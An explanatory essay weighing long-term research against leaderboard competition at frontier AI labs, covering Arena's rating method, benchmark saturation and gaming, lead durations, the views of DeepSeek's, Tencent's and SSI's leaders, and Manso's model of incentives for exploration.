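# Long-term research or leaderboard competition: the strategic choice facing frontier AI labs

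## What leaderboards are and what the labs disagree about

A frontier AI lab is a company or institute that trains AI models that are among the most capable available. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. In any one quarter, a lab has to divide a fixed number of chips and researchers between its next model release and research on new methods. The release will probably succeed, and outsiders will compare it with rival models within days. Research on new methods may fail, or take years to produce useful results.

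People in the field disagree about how labs should divide their resources between long-term research and leaderboard competition. Critics think labs spend so much on competing that they underfund the research that decides who leads later. Defenders answer that a lab that stops competing on leaderboards loses customers, money, talent and user feedback, all of which long-term research depends on.

Long-term research, in this debate, means work on new methods whose success is uncertain and whose payoff lies beyond the next model releases. One example is research on continual learning, a model's ability to keep learning from new experience after training without losing what it knew. A lab that takes on this problem cannot know which method will work, or when. *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes a test in which models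 repeatedly play a complex board game, Earthborne Rangers. Epoch has so far seen little evidence that they learn from the experience.

Product work carries less of that risk. It includes making an existing model cheaper or faster, fitting it into customers' software, and correcting faults that users complain about. The distinction between research and product work isn't sharp, since a research idea sometimes produces results within months and a product sometimes takes years. Some people call the patient strategy "long-termism", which is easily confused with longtermism, the ethical doctrine that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. The two are independent, since a lab could adopt the patient strategy purely to make more money.

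### Benchmarks and leaderboards

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists four components: a problem to solve, a dataset split into training and evaluation parts, a metric, and a public leaderboard that ranks models by score. The paper's history of benchmarks helps explain why the leaderboard is part of the definition. By the late 1980s DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, had spent years funding machine vision and translation research that promised a great deal, and it could not tell whether anyone was making progress. Benchmarks started when it switched to shared tasks with hidden test data to decide whom to fund.

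Leaderboards now influence research as well as measure performance. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe outperforming the best previous score as the main way to justify a new algorithm in machine learning. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes benchmarks as both measuring the field and governing it.

Terminal-Bench 4.0, a current example, has 66 tasks that a model carries out in a computer terminal. Automatic tests then determine whether each result passes. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, has each model do every task three times and calculates the share of attempts that pass, according to its published method, *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

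A leaderboard can also work without a fixed set of tasks. Arena, a public site formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, ranks models by users' votes. A user types a prompt, two anonymous models answer, and the user votes for the better answer before seeing the models' names. *Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) introduced the site with nine models and about 4,700 votes. On 22 November 2026, the site's text leaderboard (Arena, 2026) covered 427 models and 9,241,799 votes, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon in first place at 1,527 points.

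### How votes become a rating

Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons. Every model gets one number, its rating R, and the chance that model A beats model B depends only on the difference between the two ratings:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

If the ratings are equal, the exponent is zero and the chance of winning is 50%. A lead of 400 points gives odds of ten to one, or a chance of about 91%. Only the differences between ratings affect the predictions, so adding 100 points to every model's rating would change none of them. Arena multiplies its raw coefficients by 400 and adds 1,000 only to put the ratings in a range familiar to chess players, and it describes this step as cosmetic.

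Putting the November 2026 ratings into the formula shows how much a place on the leaderboard is worth:

| Gemini 4 Carbon (1,527) against | Rating | Gap | Expected wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon, 2nd place | 1,520 | 7 | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (High), 10th place | 1,501 | 26 | 54% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1,436 | 91 | 63% |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 1,305 | 222 | 78% |

So the best model on the board should beat the tenth in 54 votes out of 100. The difference between first and second is even harder to notice. Distinguishing a 51% win rate from 50% at the usual 95% confidence level takes roughly 9,500 head-to-head votes, far more than any user will cast. The lab in first place can still truthfully announce that it has the top-rated model.

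Arena calculates the ratings by fitting the formula to the votes. At first it used the Elo system from chess, which adjusts ratings after every game. The new rating is the old one plus K × (S − E), where S is the actual result, E is the expected one, and K is a constant that sets how far one game can move a player. This gives recent games more weight than old ones, which suits chess players, who improve and decline, but not released models, which mostly stay the same. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), an update from the research group that then ran the site, announced the switch to Bradley-Terry for this reason. The new method considers all the votes at once and finds the ratings that make them most probable (it maximises the sum, over all votes, of the logarithm of the predicted chance of the actual result). The order of the votes no longer affects the ratings, and a tie counts as half a win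 and half a loss.

The assumption that models stay the same can be wrong, as LMSYS acknowledged, because a company can change a model on its own servers without notice. When LMSYS separated the votes for two versions of GPT-4, the later version scored 49 points lower than the earlier one. LMSYS could not say whether the model had become worse or the voters had changed.

Two of Arena's rules affect the labs' incentives. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes on anonymous models count towards the ranking. Labs may also enter unreleased models under codenames, and Arena publishes scores only for those that the lab later releases and that meet Arena's policy. Arena describes this as a way to get early feedback from real users, while critics think it gives labs a way to game the ranking.

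### Composite indices

A composite index combines many benchmarks into one score per model. Version 5.0 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of nine evaluations in four categories (knowledge work, coding, science, and general), and each category counts for 25%. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks and makes up 10% of the total, so a model that passes seven more of them gains about one point on the index.

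Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) resembles Arena's ratings, with benchmarks in place of opponents. Each benchmark has a difficulty and a steepness, and a logistic curve links a model's capability to its expected score. Epoch estimates the capabilities, difficulties and steepnesses together from the results of models tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. When the index launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled human would need, that a model completes at a stated success rate.

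A lab that wants a higher score usually gets it by hill-climbing, which means making many small changes to a model and keeping each one that raises the score. This can be honest engineering, but it becomes benchmark gaming when the changes raise the score without improving the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. Contamination, intentional or not, has a similar effect. The benchmark's tasks or answers end up in the training data, so the test no longer shows how the model does on problems it has not seen. Epoch concedes that developers can make their models look more capable on its index than they are by optimising for particular benchmarks.

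Benchmarks also become saturated, meaning that the best models score so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates them. Freiesleben and Zezulka give the example of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits once used to test new techniques, on which current methods reach about 99.87%. Artificial Analysis lists 14 legacy evaluations, including two earlier versions of Terminal-Bench.

A new benchmark gives labs something new to compete on, but it does not by itself change how they build models. A paradigm is a general approach to building AI, such as pretraining large language models on text or training them to reason by reinforcement learning (rewarding successful attempts). Hill-climbing happens within a paradigm, whereas much of what people mean by long-term research is the search for the next one.

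That search can take place on benchmarks. John Jumper and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind won a share of a 2024 Nobel Prize for protein-structure models that had substantially outperformed all earlier methods on CASP, a benchmark challenge that dates from 1994. So not every effort to top a ranking is short-term work.

### How long a lead lasts

GPT-4 reached the top of Epoch AI's index on its release in March 2023 and stayed there for 352 days. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days. Epoch AI counts 17 changes at the top from February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, through June 2026, and the median stay was about seven weeks.

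Epoch counts any increase in the estimated score as a change at the top, even when it falls within the margin of error, and it recalculates old scores as new results come in. In June 2026 the news site ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had taken first place from GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 points to 160. In Epoch's analysis of early July, GPT-5.5 Pro led again by 161.29 to 161.00, with a confidence interval of 158.4 to 170.3. Epoch says a stricter test for a change of leader would make several leads moderately longer.

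The seven-week figure is for a single model. Companies keep the lead much longer, because a lab can replace its own top model with a newer one. OpenAI led for 194 days in a row with o1-mini and then o1. In 2025 it overtook itself again with o3, o3-pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro, holding first place on Epoch's scores for about seven months, from April until Gemini 3 Pro arrived in November.

Both camps cite this turnover as evidence. Advocates of long-term research argue that seven weeks in first place is a poor return on three months of computing, and that a lead is worth pursuing only if rivals cannot match it by their next release. They can point out that o1-mini and o1, two of the three longest-lasting leaders, were among the first reasoning models. Epoch AI also finds that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since those models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without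 reasoning training. This evidence is suggestive, but it rests on very few cases, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet led for 84 days without introducing a new paradigm.

Defenders of competition draw the opposite lesson. If the best model is out of date in seven weeks, a lab that sits out half a year may find several better models on the market when it returns. Epoch AI used different data to make a related argument, that a company can hardly keep a market advantage with a fixed level of capability because open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. The company must keep improving its models or excel at other services, such as integrations. The second option weakens the case that short leads force labs to compete for rank, because a company could in principle keep its customers while ranked fifth.

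The turnover figures show how quickly a model loses first place, but they do not measure what the lab gained from holding it or gave up to win it, so they cannot settle the disagreement alone.

### Three separate questions

Arguments about the choice often treat three separate questions as one. One is whether competition causes labs to act as they do. For example, would a lab have released a model in a given month, or moved researchers off a project, if no rival had been close behind? Release dates, budgets and staff testimony can help answer this.

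A lab may chase leaderboard rank because its competitors do, and still be making a mistake given its own goals. To show that competition justifies this choice, one would need to know what the lab is trying to achieve and have evidence about what happens to labs that choose differently.

Each lab could be right to race, given that the others do, and the race could still leave the field no better off. Spectators in a stadium who stand up to see better are in a similar position, since nobody sees better once everyone is standing. But a flawed contest can also produce good results. Quanta quotes the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who has written a book on benchmarks, calling them "the mistake that made machine learning".

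One factual dispute is over how far a model can climb the rankings without getting better, and another is over whether rankings still track real progress. If they do, chasing rank and doing good research overlap more than the critics allow. Others are over how much competition has redirected the labs' budgets and agendas, and whether improving today's models leads towards the long-term goal or a dead end. Whether a lab can stay out of the race without serious harm to itself matters most for judging whether competing is justified. For the field and the public, it matters a great deal whether competition pushes models out before they are ready, and whether rival labs could slow down together if they wanted to.

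## The case for putting long-term research first

Many of the people who argue for putting long-term research first work at labs that are not in the lead. They include Yao Shunyu, chief AI scientist at Tencent, the Chinese internet company behind WeChat, and Liang Wenfeng, founder of DeepSeek, a Chinese lab that publishes its models for anyone to use. A lab that ranks low has an obvious motive to say that rankings matter little. That doesn't make the argument wrong, and Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and helped set off the race, has made a similar one.

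### Safe problems and open ones

Yao, who worked at OpenAI before he moved to Tencent, joined a panel at the AGI-Next summit in Beijing on 10 January 2026. The moderator asked how likely it was that a Chinese team would lead the world in AI within three to five years. In the translation published in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), Yao calls the probability "quite high" but doubts that China has enough people willing to take very risky bets.

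He gave pretraining as an example. It is technically hard, but OpenAI and others had shown that it could work, so Chinese teams were confident of figuring it out within months. Nobody has shown the same for long-term memory or continual learning. People who might work on these problems don't know how to start or whether they can be solved, so they choose safer ones.

Yao also said that China tends to place a lot of weight on leaderboard rankings. He praised DeepSeek for caring less about scores than about what is the right thing to do and what feels good or bad in real use. As an example of the latter, he said that Anthropic's Claude may not top the coding leaderboards, but everyone knows it is among the most usable models.

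Asking what is right to do might lead a lab to continual learning, but asking what works in use leads to better products, which is near-term work. So even if Yao is right that rankings are a poor guide, a lab could take his advice and still do no long-term research.

His remarks at a Tencent conference in June 2026 were mostly about usefulness. *10 Key Reflections on China's Tech Giant Tencent’s AI Second Half* (Jiang, 2026) explains that leaderboard questions are clearly worded and contain all the information needed, whereas a user may only ask whether a proposal works. To answer, the model has to know the document, the earlier discussions and the customer the proposal is for. Tencent released a preview of its Hy3 model partly to find faults that the leaderboards had missed. Such faults are a good reason to distrust leaderboards, but also a reason to release models early, which the other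 side of the debate recommends.

Yao described a good AI organisation as a balanced triangle of solid foundations, useful products and frontier exploration, and did not say that research should come before everything else. He was also answering complaints that Tencent had been slow on AI, according to Zheng and Liao in *Tencent Pushes Back on AI Lag Criticism, Calling AI a ‘Long-Term Game’*.

Chinese labs may also choose safe problems because they have too little computing power left for riskier research. Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, told the January panel that OpenAI and other US labs put a huge amount of computing power into next-generation research, while his team used most of its own to meet delivery requirements. If Lin is right, a team that ignored every leaderboard could still have few chips left for exploration.

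### Restraint at DeepSeek

Liang explained his reasoning in a July 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet Waves, which ChinaTalk translated. Most Chinese companies at the time built applications on a copy of Llama, Meta's freely available model. Liang thought this made sense for a company that wanted applications. DeepSeek's goal was artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks, and he thought this required studying new model designs. He estimated that the best Chinese teams needed four times as much computing power as the world's best to get the same result. He attributed a factor of two to model structure and training, and another factor of two to inefficient use of data.

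Liang said the real gap between Chinese AI and its leading rivals was between imitation and originality, not the year or two that people often cited, and that China would always be a follower if it only imitated. Asked how DeepSeek could profit from ideas it published, he said that secrecy gives only temporary protection. Rivals can copy a method, but copying takes time and money, and they cannot easily copy a team that has learned how to invent. He also thought that hard problems attract the best researchers, a reply to the claim that a lab needs a high rank to recruit.

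His way of organising research follows from this. Nobody assigns roles in advance, and anyone with an idea can use the training cluster without asking for approval. Once an idea shows promise, management moves people and chips to it. Multi-head latent attention, a design that cut one kind of memory use to between 5% and 13% of the usual level, began with one young researcher's interest. DeepSeek then formed a team, which took months to get it working. This is the best example of Liang's method succeeding, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek can sustain a search that takes years.

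The source for Liang's more recent views is of uncertain reliability. It is a 42-page PDF that circulated in China in July 2026, presented as the transcript of a meeting with investors on 20 May. According to a note in the file, speech-recognition software transcribed about 3 hours and 44 minutes of audio and an AI tidied up the text, without separating the speakers. The Chinese journalist 姚 (2026), in *这份42页的PDF，确实很“梁文锋”*, searched for the original audio and for public confirmation by Liang or DeepSeek, and found neither. Feng (2026), in *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak*, also reported that DeepSeek had not officially confirmed the document.

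The PDF is probably broadly genuine. Institutions that had invested in DeepSeek told a Chinese newspaper, National Business Daily, that the meeting took place in May and that the content was true. *DeepSeek's financing insider information exposed* (Liu, 2026) had described a "four-hour meeting" in June, before the PDF appeared. Bloomberg had also reported separately that DeepSeek's managers were telling investors they would put groundbreaking research ahead of short-term commercialisation (Fan and Li, 2026, *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*). We can therefore be fairly confident of Liang's general position, but any single sentence or number in the PDF may be wrong.

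In the transcript of an investor meeting, Liang Wenfeng says DeepSeek gives things up to raise its chance of reaching AGI, and he calls this restraint a strategy. 凤凰网's *梁文锋四小时投资人会议内容曝光* (2026), a Chinese digest of the meeting, lists video generation, 3D, and world models (systems that learn to simulate their surroundings) among the things given up. Liang also said DeepSeek had deliberately left many existing products unimproved, according to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*. He expects continual learning to follow today's agents, and after that AI that helps build its own successor.

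In the questions and answers translated in The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting* (2026), Liang says he puts continual learning first because a model that could keep learning would greatly speed up DeepSeek's own research. Without it, people have to build general intelligence by hand, which takes a great deal of data and labour. DeepSeek therefore wants each model to be useful to its own researchers first, so that they can build the next one faster. Liang admits that neither DeepSeek nor anyone else has found a method for continual learning that works.

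DeepSeek also sets no performance targets. *Despite China's 996 culture, DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng says his workers don't* (Royle, 2026) quotes Liang as saying that formal work should take up no more than half of an employee's time. Employees can spend the other half however they like. They rarely work overtime, because "research needs a relaxed environment" and because DeepSeek does very few things. Royle describes Liang's audience as staff rather than investors.

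In the same transcript, however, Liang says that half of the company, including half of its core researchers, is labelling data, and that few people are working on continual learning. Data labelling is far from curiosity-driven research, so even the lab that people most often hold up as an example of patience seems to spend much of its effort improving the current kind of model.

### Sutskever's return to research

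Sutskever made his argument in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. From 2012 to 2020, he said, AI researchers tried many ideas. From 2020 to 2025, they mostly scaled up one recipe, pretraining, by adding data and computing power. Companies liked scaling because it was a low-risk investment, whereas a research project may produce nothing. But data is finite, and he doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform what models can do. He concluded that the field was going back to research, this time with much bigger computers.

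He was also puzzled that models could do so well on difficult tests and still make elementary mistakes. A model asked to fix a bug may introduce a second one, and when the user points that out, bring back the first. One explanation he offered was that researchers choose training tasks with the tests in mind, so the models do well on the tests but generalise poorly beyond them. If so, leaderboards are partly responsible for the poor generalisation, because they influence what researchers train models to do.

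After leaving OpenAI, Sutskever founded SSI to work on superintelligence without selling products along the way. He argued that its disadvantage in computing power was smaller than it looked, because larger rivals use much of theirs to serve customers. New ideas also don't always need the biggest computers. "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used no more than 64 graphics chips of that time.

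Sutskever had already softened part of his position by the time of the interview. He still saw an advantage in staying out of day-to-day market competition, but he had come to put more weight on releasing AI gradually, so that people could see what it does. He also said that SSI might change its plan if the research took too long. Days later he clarified online that scaling current methods would keep bringing improvements, but that something important would still be missing. This makes his case for research more modest, since it rests only on the view that continued scaling will not produce the kind of intelligence he is after.

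### What the case depends on

All three expect new paradigms, rather than small improvements, to decide who leads. The long leads of OpenAI's first reasoning models fit this view, but Yao's own forecasts fit it less well. In January he named OpenAI as the company most likely to lead the next paradigm, even though he thought commercialisation had weakened its ability to innovate. He also expected models that learn on their own to arrive gradually, and thought this had already begun. If he is right on both points, an intensely commercial lab may produce the next paradigm, and there may be no clear moment when it takes the lead. Whether the field needs a new paradigm at all is also disputed.

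Yao and Liang also say that other labs can copy a new paradigm quickly. OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024, and DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, in January 2025. Liang concludes that a lab which only copies will always be behind. But this speed is also a reason to copy, since a follower four months behind doesn't have to pay for all the ideas that failed. Liang's interviewer said in 2024 that companies in China usually reason this way. They expect a new generation of models within a few months, so they may as well wait for it and work on applications.

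Advocates of long-term research have to be careful when they claim that a lead of a few weeks is worth little, because they also need a lead of a few months to be worth a lot. Otherwise, the lab that invents a paradigm gains hardly anything over the labs that copy it. In the Chinese digest of the May meeting, Liang ranks cost first and time second among the factors that decide competition between frontier models, and says that being a few months earlier or later can change the outcome completely. That view is only just consistent with dismissing a seven-week lead, and it would be a poor argument for ignoring release dates.

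Finally, the case assumes that people do better exploratory work when nobody judges them by quarterly numbers. DeepSeek's record is weak evidence for this, since the company also hires unusually able people and had a rich owner. Better evidence comes from biology, where *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with similarly accomplished scientists on ordinary US government grants. The institute tolerates early failure and gives researchers long-term support, while the government grants have shorter review cycles. The Hughes scientists produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate, and their research moved into new areas more often. The institute may have been good at choosing people who would have done well anyway, and academic biologists, unlike AI labs, don't have customers who can leave for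 a rival. Still, the result gives Liang's argument some support.

### Why tolerance of failure matters

The economist Gustavo Manso gave the argument a formal basis in *Motivating Innovation* (2011). In his model, an employer hires a worker for two periods. In each period the worker can use a known method, which succeeds with probability p, try a new one, whose probability of success is unknown, or shirk. The new method initially looks less likely to succeed than the known one, but a single success would raise its estimated probability above p, making it worth using again.

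Manso then asks what pay would get the worker to explore at the lowest cost to the employer. Paying for success in the first period discourages exploration, because the known method is the surer way to earn that money. The best contract tolerates early failure, and sometimes even rewards it, while paying well for later success. If the employer only wants the known method used well, ordinary pay for performance is better. The model therefore describes the incentives a lab needs if it wants exploration, but it doesn't imply that every lab should explore.

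In an example with invented numbers, a lab can use a known method that yields 10 in each of two periods, or try a new one that yields only 5 in the first period while the lab works on it. The new method has a 0.3 probability of yielding 40 in the second period. Otherwise, the lab goes back to the known method and gets 10.

| Choice | First period | Second period if the idea works (30%) | Second period if it fails (70%) | Expected total |
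|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known method | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| New method, funding continues | 5 | 40 | 10 | 24 |
| New method, failure ends funding | 5 | 40 | 0 | 17 |

With a patient funder, the new method is worth 5 + (0.3 × 40) + (0.7 × 10) = 5 + 12 + 7 = 24, which is more than the safe choice's 20. If failure ends the lab's funding, the new method loses the 7 and is worth only 17, so the safe choice is better. The idea is equally promising in both cases, and the totals differ only because of what happens to the lab if the idea fails.

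An even less patient funder might look only at first-period results and drop any lab that earns less than 10. The new method would then be worth 5, because the funder would leave before finding out whether it worked. Critics fear that quarterly targets and leaderboards have roughly this effect.

With the other numbers fixed, however, a funder's patience changes the decision only when the new method's chance of success is between about 17% and 37.5%. Below that range, the method isn't worth trying even with a patient funder, and above it, the method is worthwhile even if the funder doesn't tolerate failure.

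Copying can remove the lab's reason to explore. In the example, if rivals copy the breakthrough so fast that it yields 26 instead of 40, the new method is worth 19.8 even with a patient funder, and the lab should stick to what it knows. The faster paradigms spread, the less reason a lab has to invent them, however much the field as a whole would benefit. Liang's best reply is that rivals can't copy the team a lab builds by inventing, and that team can do it again. If the team is worth enough in later periods, which a two-period model leaves out, exploring can still be the better choice.

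### Finding a funder who waits

Long-term research depends on a funder willing to pay for research that may fail. DeepSeek had one in High-Flyer, Liang's own hedge fund, and in 2024 he said that money had never been the problem. Reuters reported that by June 2026 the lab had raised outside capital after years of refusing it, amid growing pressure from domestic rivals. If Liang eventually needed outside investors, a founder without a hedge fund would presumably need them sooner.

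At the May meeting, an investor asked Liang how he would balance pure research against the demands of the capital market. Liang replied that DeepSeek could do both. If technical progress stopped, he said, the company could put all its effort into selling access to its models, which he thought would be enough to support a listed company. He rejected a comparison with Bell Labs, AT&T's research laboratory, saying that DeepSeek, unlike Bell Labs, needs to commercialise its work.

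In the example, this fallback is the 10 that the lab earns after the new method fails, but it could be smaller. Exploration still beats the known method if the lab can expect to earn about 4.3 after a failure, or has at least a 43% chance of keeping its funding and earning the full 10. So a lab needs only a fairly patient funder or a modest business to fall back on.

The fallback depends on how rivals are doing, which weakens this reply. Liang was describing a world in which progress stops for everyone. If DeepSeek's research failed while other labs kept improving, it would be selling access to an outdated model, and customers could leave. A lab that explores therefore has reason to stay reasonably close to the frontier, which limits how far it can ignore the competition.

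### Telling patience from drift

A lab that has produced nothing for two years may be close to a breakthrough or may be wasting money, and it is hard to tell which from the outside. Tolerating failure makes the problem worse because it also protects people who aren't getting anywhere. Manso's model represents this risk as a worker who does nothing, which is one reason his contracts combine early tolerance with large rewards for eventual success.

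Liang answers that early research costs so little that a lab has little to waste. When an investor asked how he divides researchers between continual learning and more certain goals, he said that there was nothing to allocate. Exploratory work needs ideas and very few chips, and he compared it to a lucky dip that anyone can reach into. The work becomes expensive only after an idea has shown promise. Sutskever's point about the transformer supports this, because it suggests that a lab can test an important idea on a small scale before paying to scale it up.

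It is a good answer for the kind of idea that works visibly on a small cluster.

 

This approach works less well for ideas that show their value only at scale, and Liang described computing power as DeepSeek's biggest constraint. Someone also has to decide which ideas are promising. Liang says he can't tell whether success comes from talent or from something else, so he has no rule for picking winners in advance.

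A funder can still ask for evidence long before a research team has anything to sell. The team can show that a method beats the standard one on a small model, or that its advantage grows with model size, and it can report which ideas it has ruled out. DeepSeek publishes papers and models, so outsiders can check some of this evidence, whereas a secretive lab's backers have to trust it. Liang himself says that continual learning doesn't yet have a working method to check.

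## The case for competing for rank and releasing often

A lab that releases a model every few months can show its backers finished work instead of asking them to judge half-finished research. On the AGI-Next panel in January 2026, Tang Jie, founder and chief scientist of the Beijing lab Zhipu, gave a harsher reason to hurry. In ChinaTalk's translation, he said that large models now compete mainly on speed and timing, and that if a bet fails, half a year may be gone. Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* (2026) instead translates him as saying that a lead of even six months in some use may be enough to survive. In both versions, he was talking about agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user, and not about research in general.

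Zhipu's own history shows the limits of speed. In 2023 it hurried to put a chat system online, but by the time it launched, around August or September, a dozen big models were already on the market. None had attracted as many users as expected. Tang concluded that chat alone didn't solve real problems, so launching first would probably not have helped much. In early 2025, after intense internal debate, Zhipu bet on coding, and he thinks it chose well.

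Tang also supports long-term research. At the same summit, he named new model designs and continual learning among his goals for 2026. His position is typical of this side of the debate, which mostly holds that competing makes long-term research possible. The arguments for that view vary widely in strength.

### Revenue pays for chips

Defenders of competition would rather earn money from customers than rely on a funder who will wait, as advocates of patience must. "Revenue funds the next leap," OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, wrote in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* in January 2026. According to *OpenAI's Financial Gamble*, she pointed out that the company's computing capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 1.9 in 2025, while revenue grew from $2 billion to more than $20 billion. She believes that more computing power would have brought in customers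 and money even faster. These figures are weak evidence for her claim, because capacity and revenue would also have risen together if investors had paid for the chips and demand had grown for other reasons.

Anthropic's revenue now covers all of its computing costs. The company filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, and The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) gives the figures. In the first half of 2025, computing cost $2.33 billion, or 201% of revenue, so investors had to cover about half of it. In the first half of 2026, it cost $8.95 billion, but revenue had reached $16.3 billion, which left more than $7 billion for salaries and other costs. Part of that computing serves customers, so not all of this spending is on research, but very few patient funders could provide money on this scale.

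Keeping the revenue seems to require new models. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the last quarter came from models less than six months old. Anthropic would not necessarily lose 80% of its revenue if it stopped releasing models for six months, because many of the customers who move to a new Claude might have stayed with the old one if there had been nothing newer.

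Yao, cited in the last section as a critic of leaderboards, gives the best reason to expect business customers to leave. He imagines an employee who earns $200,000 a year and has ten tasks a day. A strong model does eight or nine correctly, and a weaker one does five or six. Since the employee doesn't know which tasks the weaker model will get wrong, they have to put extra effort into checking its work. Yao puts the strong model at $200 a month and the weaker one at $20 or $50. The difference is about 1% of the employee's salary, so paying for the better model is an easy decision.

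The revenue argument is much stronger for a lab that sells coding tools to companies than for one with a popular chatbot. Yao thinks most people usually can't feel ChatGPT's improvement from one year to the next, because they use it as a better search engine. In Geopolitechs' translation, he adds that a consumer product's number of daily users often has no positive relation to the model's intelligence.

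### Where researchers and investors go

The second argument is that the best researchers want to work on the best model, and that investors want to own part of the lab that has it. A lab that falls behind would then lose the people and money it needs to catch up.

Investors react to signs of weakness. Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed from 145% to 45% in the third quarter of 2026, and Yeni Şafak reports that estimates of its value fell from $2 trillion in mid-August to roughly $1.5 trillion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, partly blames a period when Anthropic's models were weaker in practice relative to its rivals'. This is one commentator's explanation, and he also mentions data retention problems and a possible seasonal dip.

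Some investors care more about customers than about models. Jenny Xiao, a partner at Leonis Capital and a former OpenAI researcher, told the Financial Times that whether OpenAI has the best model is "the wrong question", because its advantage is now its users' habits. The report, reprinted in The Irish Times as *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*, also describes researchers leaving OpenAI, including one who wanted to work on continual learning. A high rank may help a lab recruit people who want to improve today's models, but it isn't clear that it helps keep people who want to replace those models. The argument that rank helps labs recruit and keep researchers has the weakest evidence of all the arguments for competing.

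### Faults that only users find

Zhipu released its GLM-4.5 model on 28 July 2025. Chinese labs kept overtaking one another, Tang said, and "on that particular day, we were in front." Then users asked the model to build a version of the video game Plants vs. Zombies from a single prompt. The interface, scoring and moving zombies all had to work together, and the result was full of bugs. Zhipu responded by collecting many programming environments in which software could check the model's work, and trained the model in them by reinforcement learning. According to Tang, this also led to very good scores on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs.

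Lin told the summit a similar story about one of Alibaba's Qwen image-editing models. When a user asked it to remove a person from a picture, the person disappeared but everything else shifted slightly. Laying the new image over the old one revealed a blur, which made the result useless for professional editing. Lin said his team would never have thought to check for this if open-source users hadn't told them, and the next version mostly fixed it.

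Both labs had tested their models beforehand, but people write tests for problems they can imagine, and a large number of users will try things nobody at the lab imagined. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, claims more generally that deployment strengthens research by speeding up feedback.

This is a strong argument for releasing models, but a weaker one for releasing them often or trying to be first. Users would have found the same bugs in GLM-4.5 if it had come out in September and ranked fourth. A large company can also get some of the feedback without a public release. Yao said that a company with 100,000 employees could learn from how its own staff use a model, while smaller firms have to buy such data. The faults that users report are also in the current product, and those reported here, such as the zombies and the blurred picture, did not give anyone a method for continual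 learning.

### Giving society time to adjust

OpenAI has long argued that the public is better off seeing AI improve in steps. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023) that a gradual transition gives people, governments and institutions time to understand the change and respond. If a lab works in secret for five years and then releases a system far more capable than any before it, schools, employers and regulators have to react to the whole change at once, and the lab has had no chance to learn from smaller mistakes. Sutskever came to give this argument more weight even though he had planned to skip intermediate products, which lends it some support.

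The argument supports releasing models in small steps, but those steps can add up to slow or fast progress. A lab could release a slightly better model every quarter and reach a given level in ten years, or release one every month and get there in two. The monthly schedule would give society much less time to adjust. Anthropic acknowledges in its IPO filing that new models could develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. If a lab can't keep up with its own models, schools and regulators probably can't either.

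The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that it may not discover some capabilities until after it has deployed a model, and may then have to withdraw it. A defender of frequent releases can cite this as proof that laboratory tests aren't enough. The magazine objects that ordinary users then run the risks of an experiment. Both points are right, and together they favour starting with a limited release to people who know what they are testing.

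### A score the lab doesn't set itself

A lab that pursues long-term research can easily fool itself. Its researchers choose the problem, design the test and decide whether the result is good enough, usually after years of hoping that it will be. The lab's managers have the same difficulty judging their own teams that DARPA had judging the projects it funded. It is hard to keep believing that one's own method is ahead if a rival's model solves twice as many of the same tasks.

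Lin said his team used benchmarks this way, paying particular attention to SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench because their tasks resemble real programming work. In July 2025, the team thought scores of 67 and 69 on SWE-bench were pretty good, but by January models were scoring above 75. A lab that measures itself against scores rising this fast won't stay satisfied with its own results for long.

Public scores can also make a lab look stronger than it is. Tang warned that China's success with open models might make people think China had overtaken the United States, when the gap might be widening, because most American models are closed. A ranking also leaves out whatever rivals haven't released. The value of competing for rank as a discipline depends on how hard it is to raise a score without improving the model.

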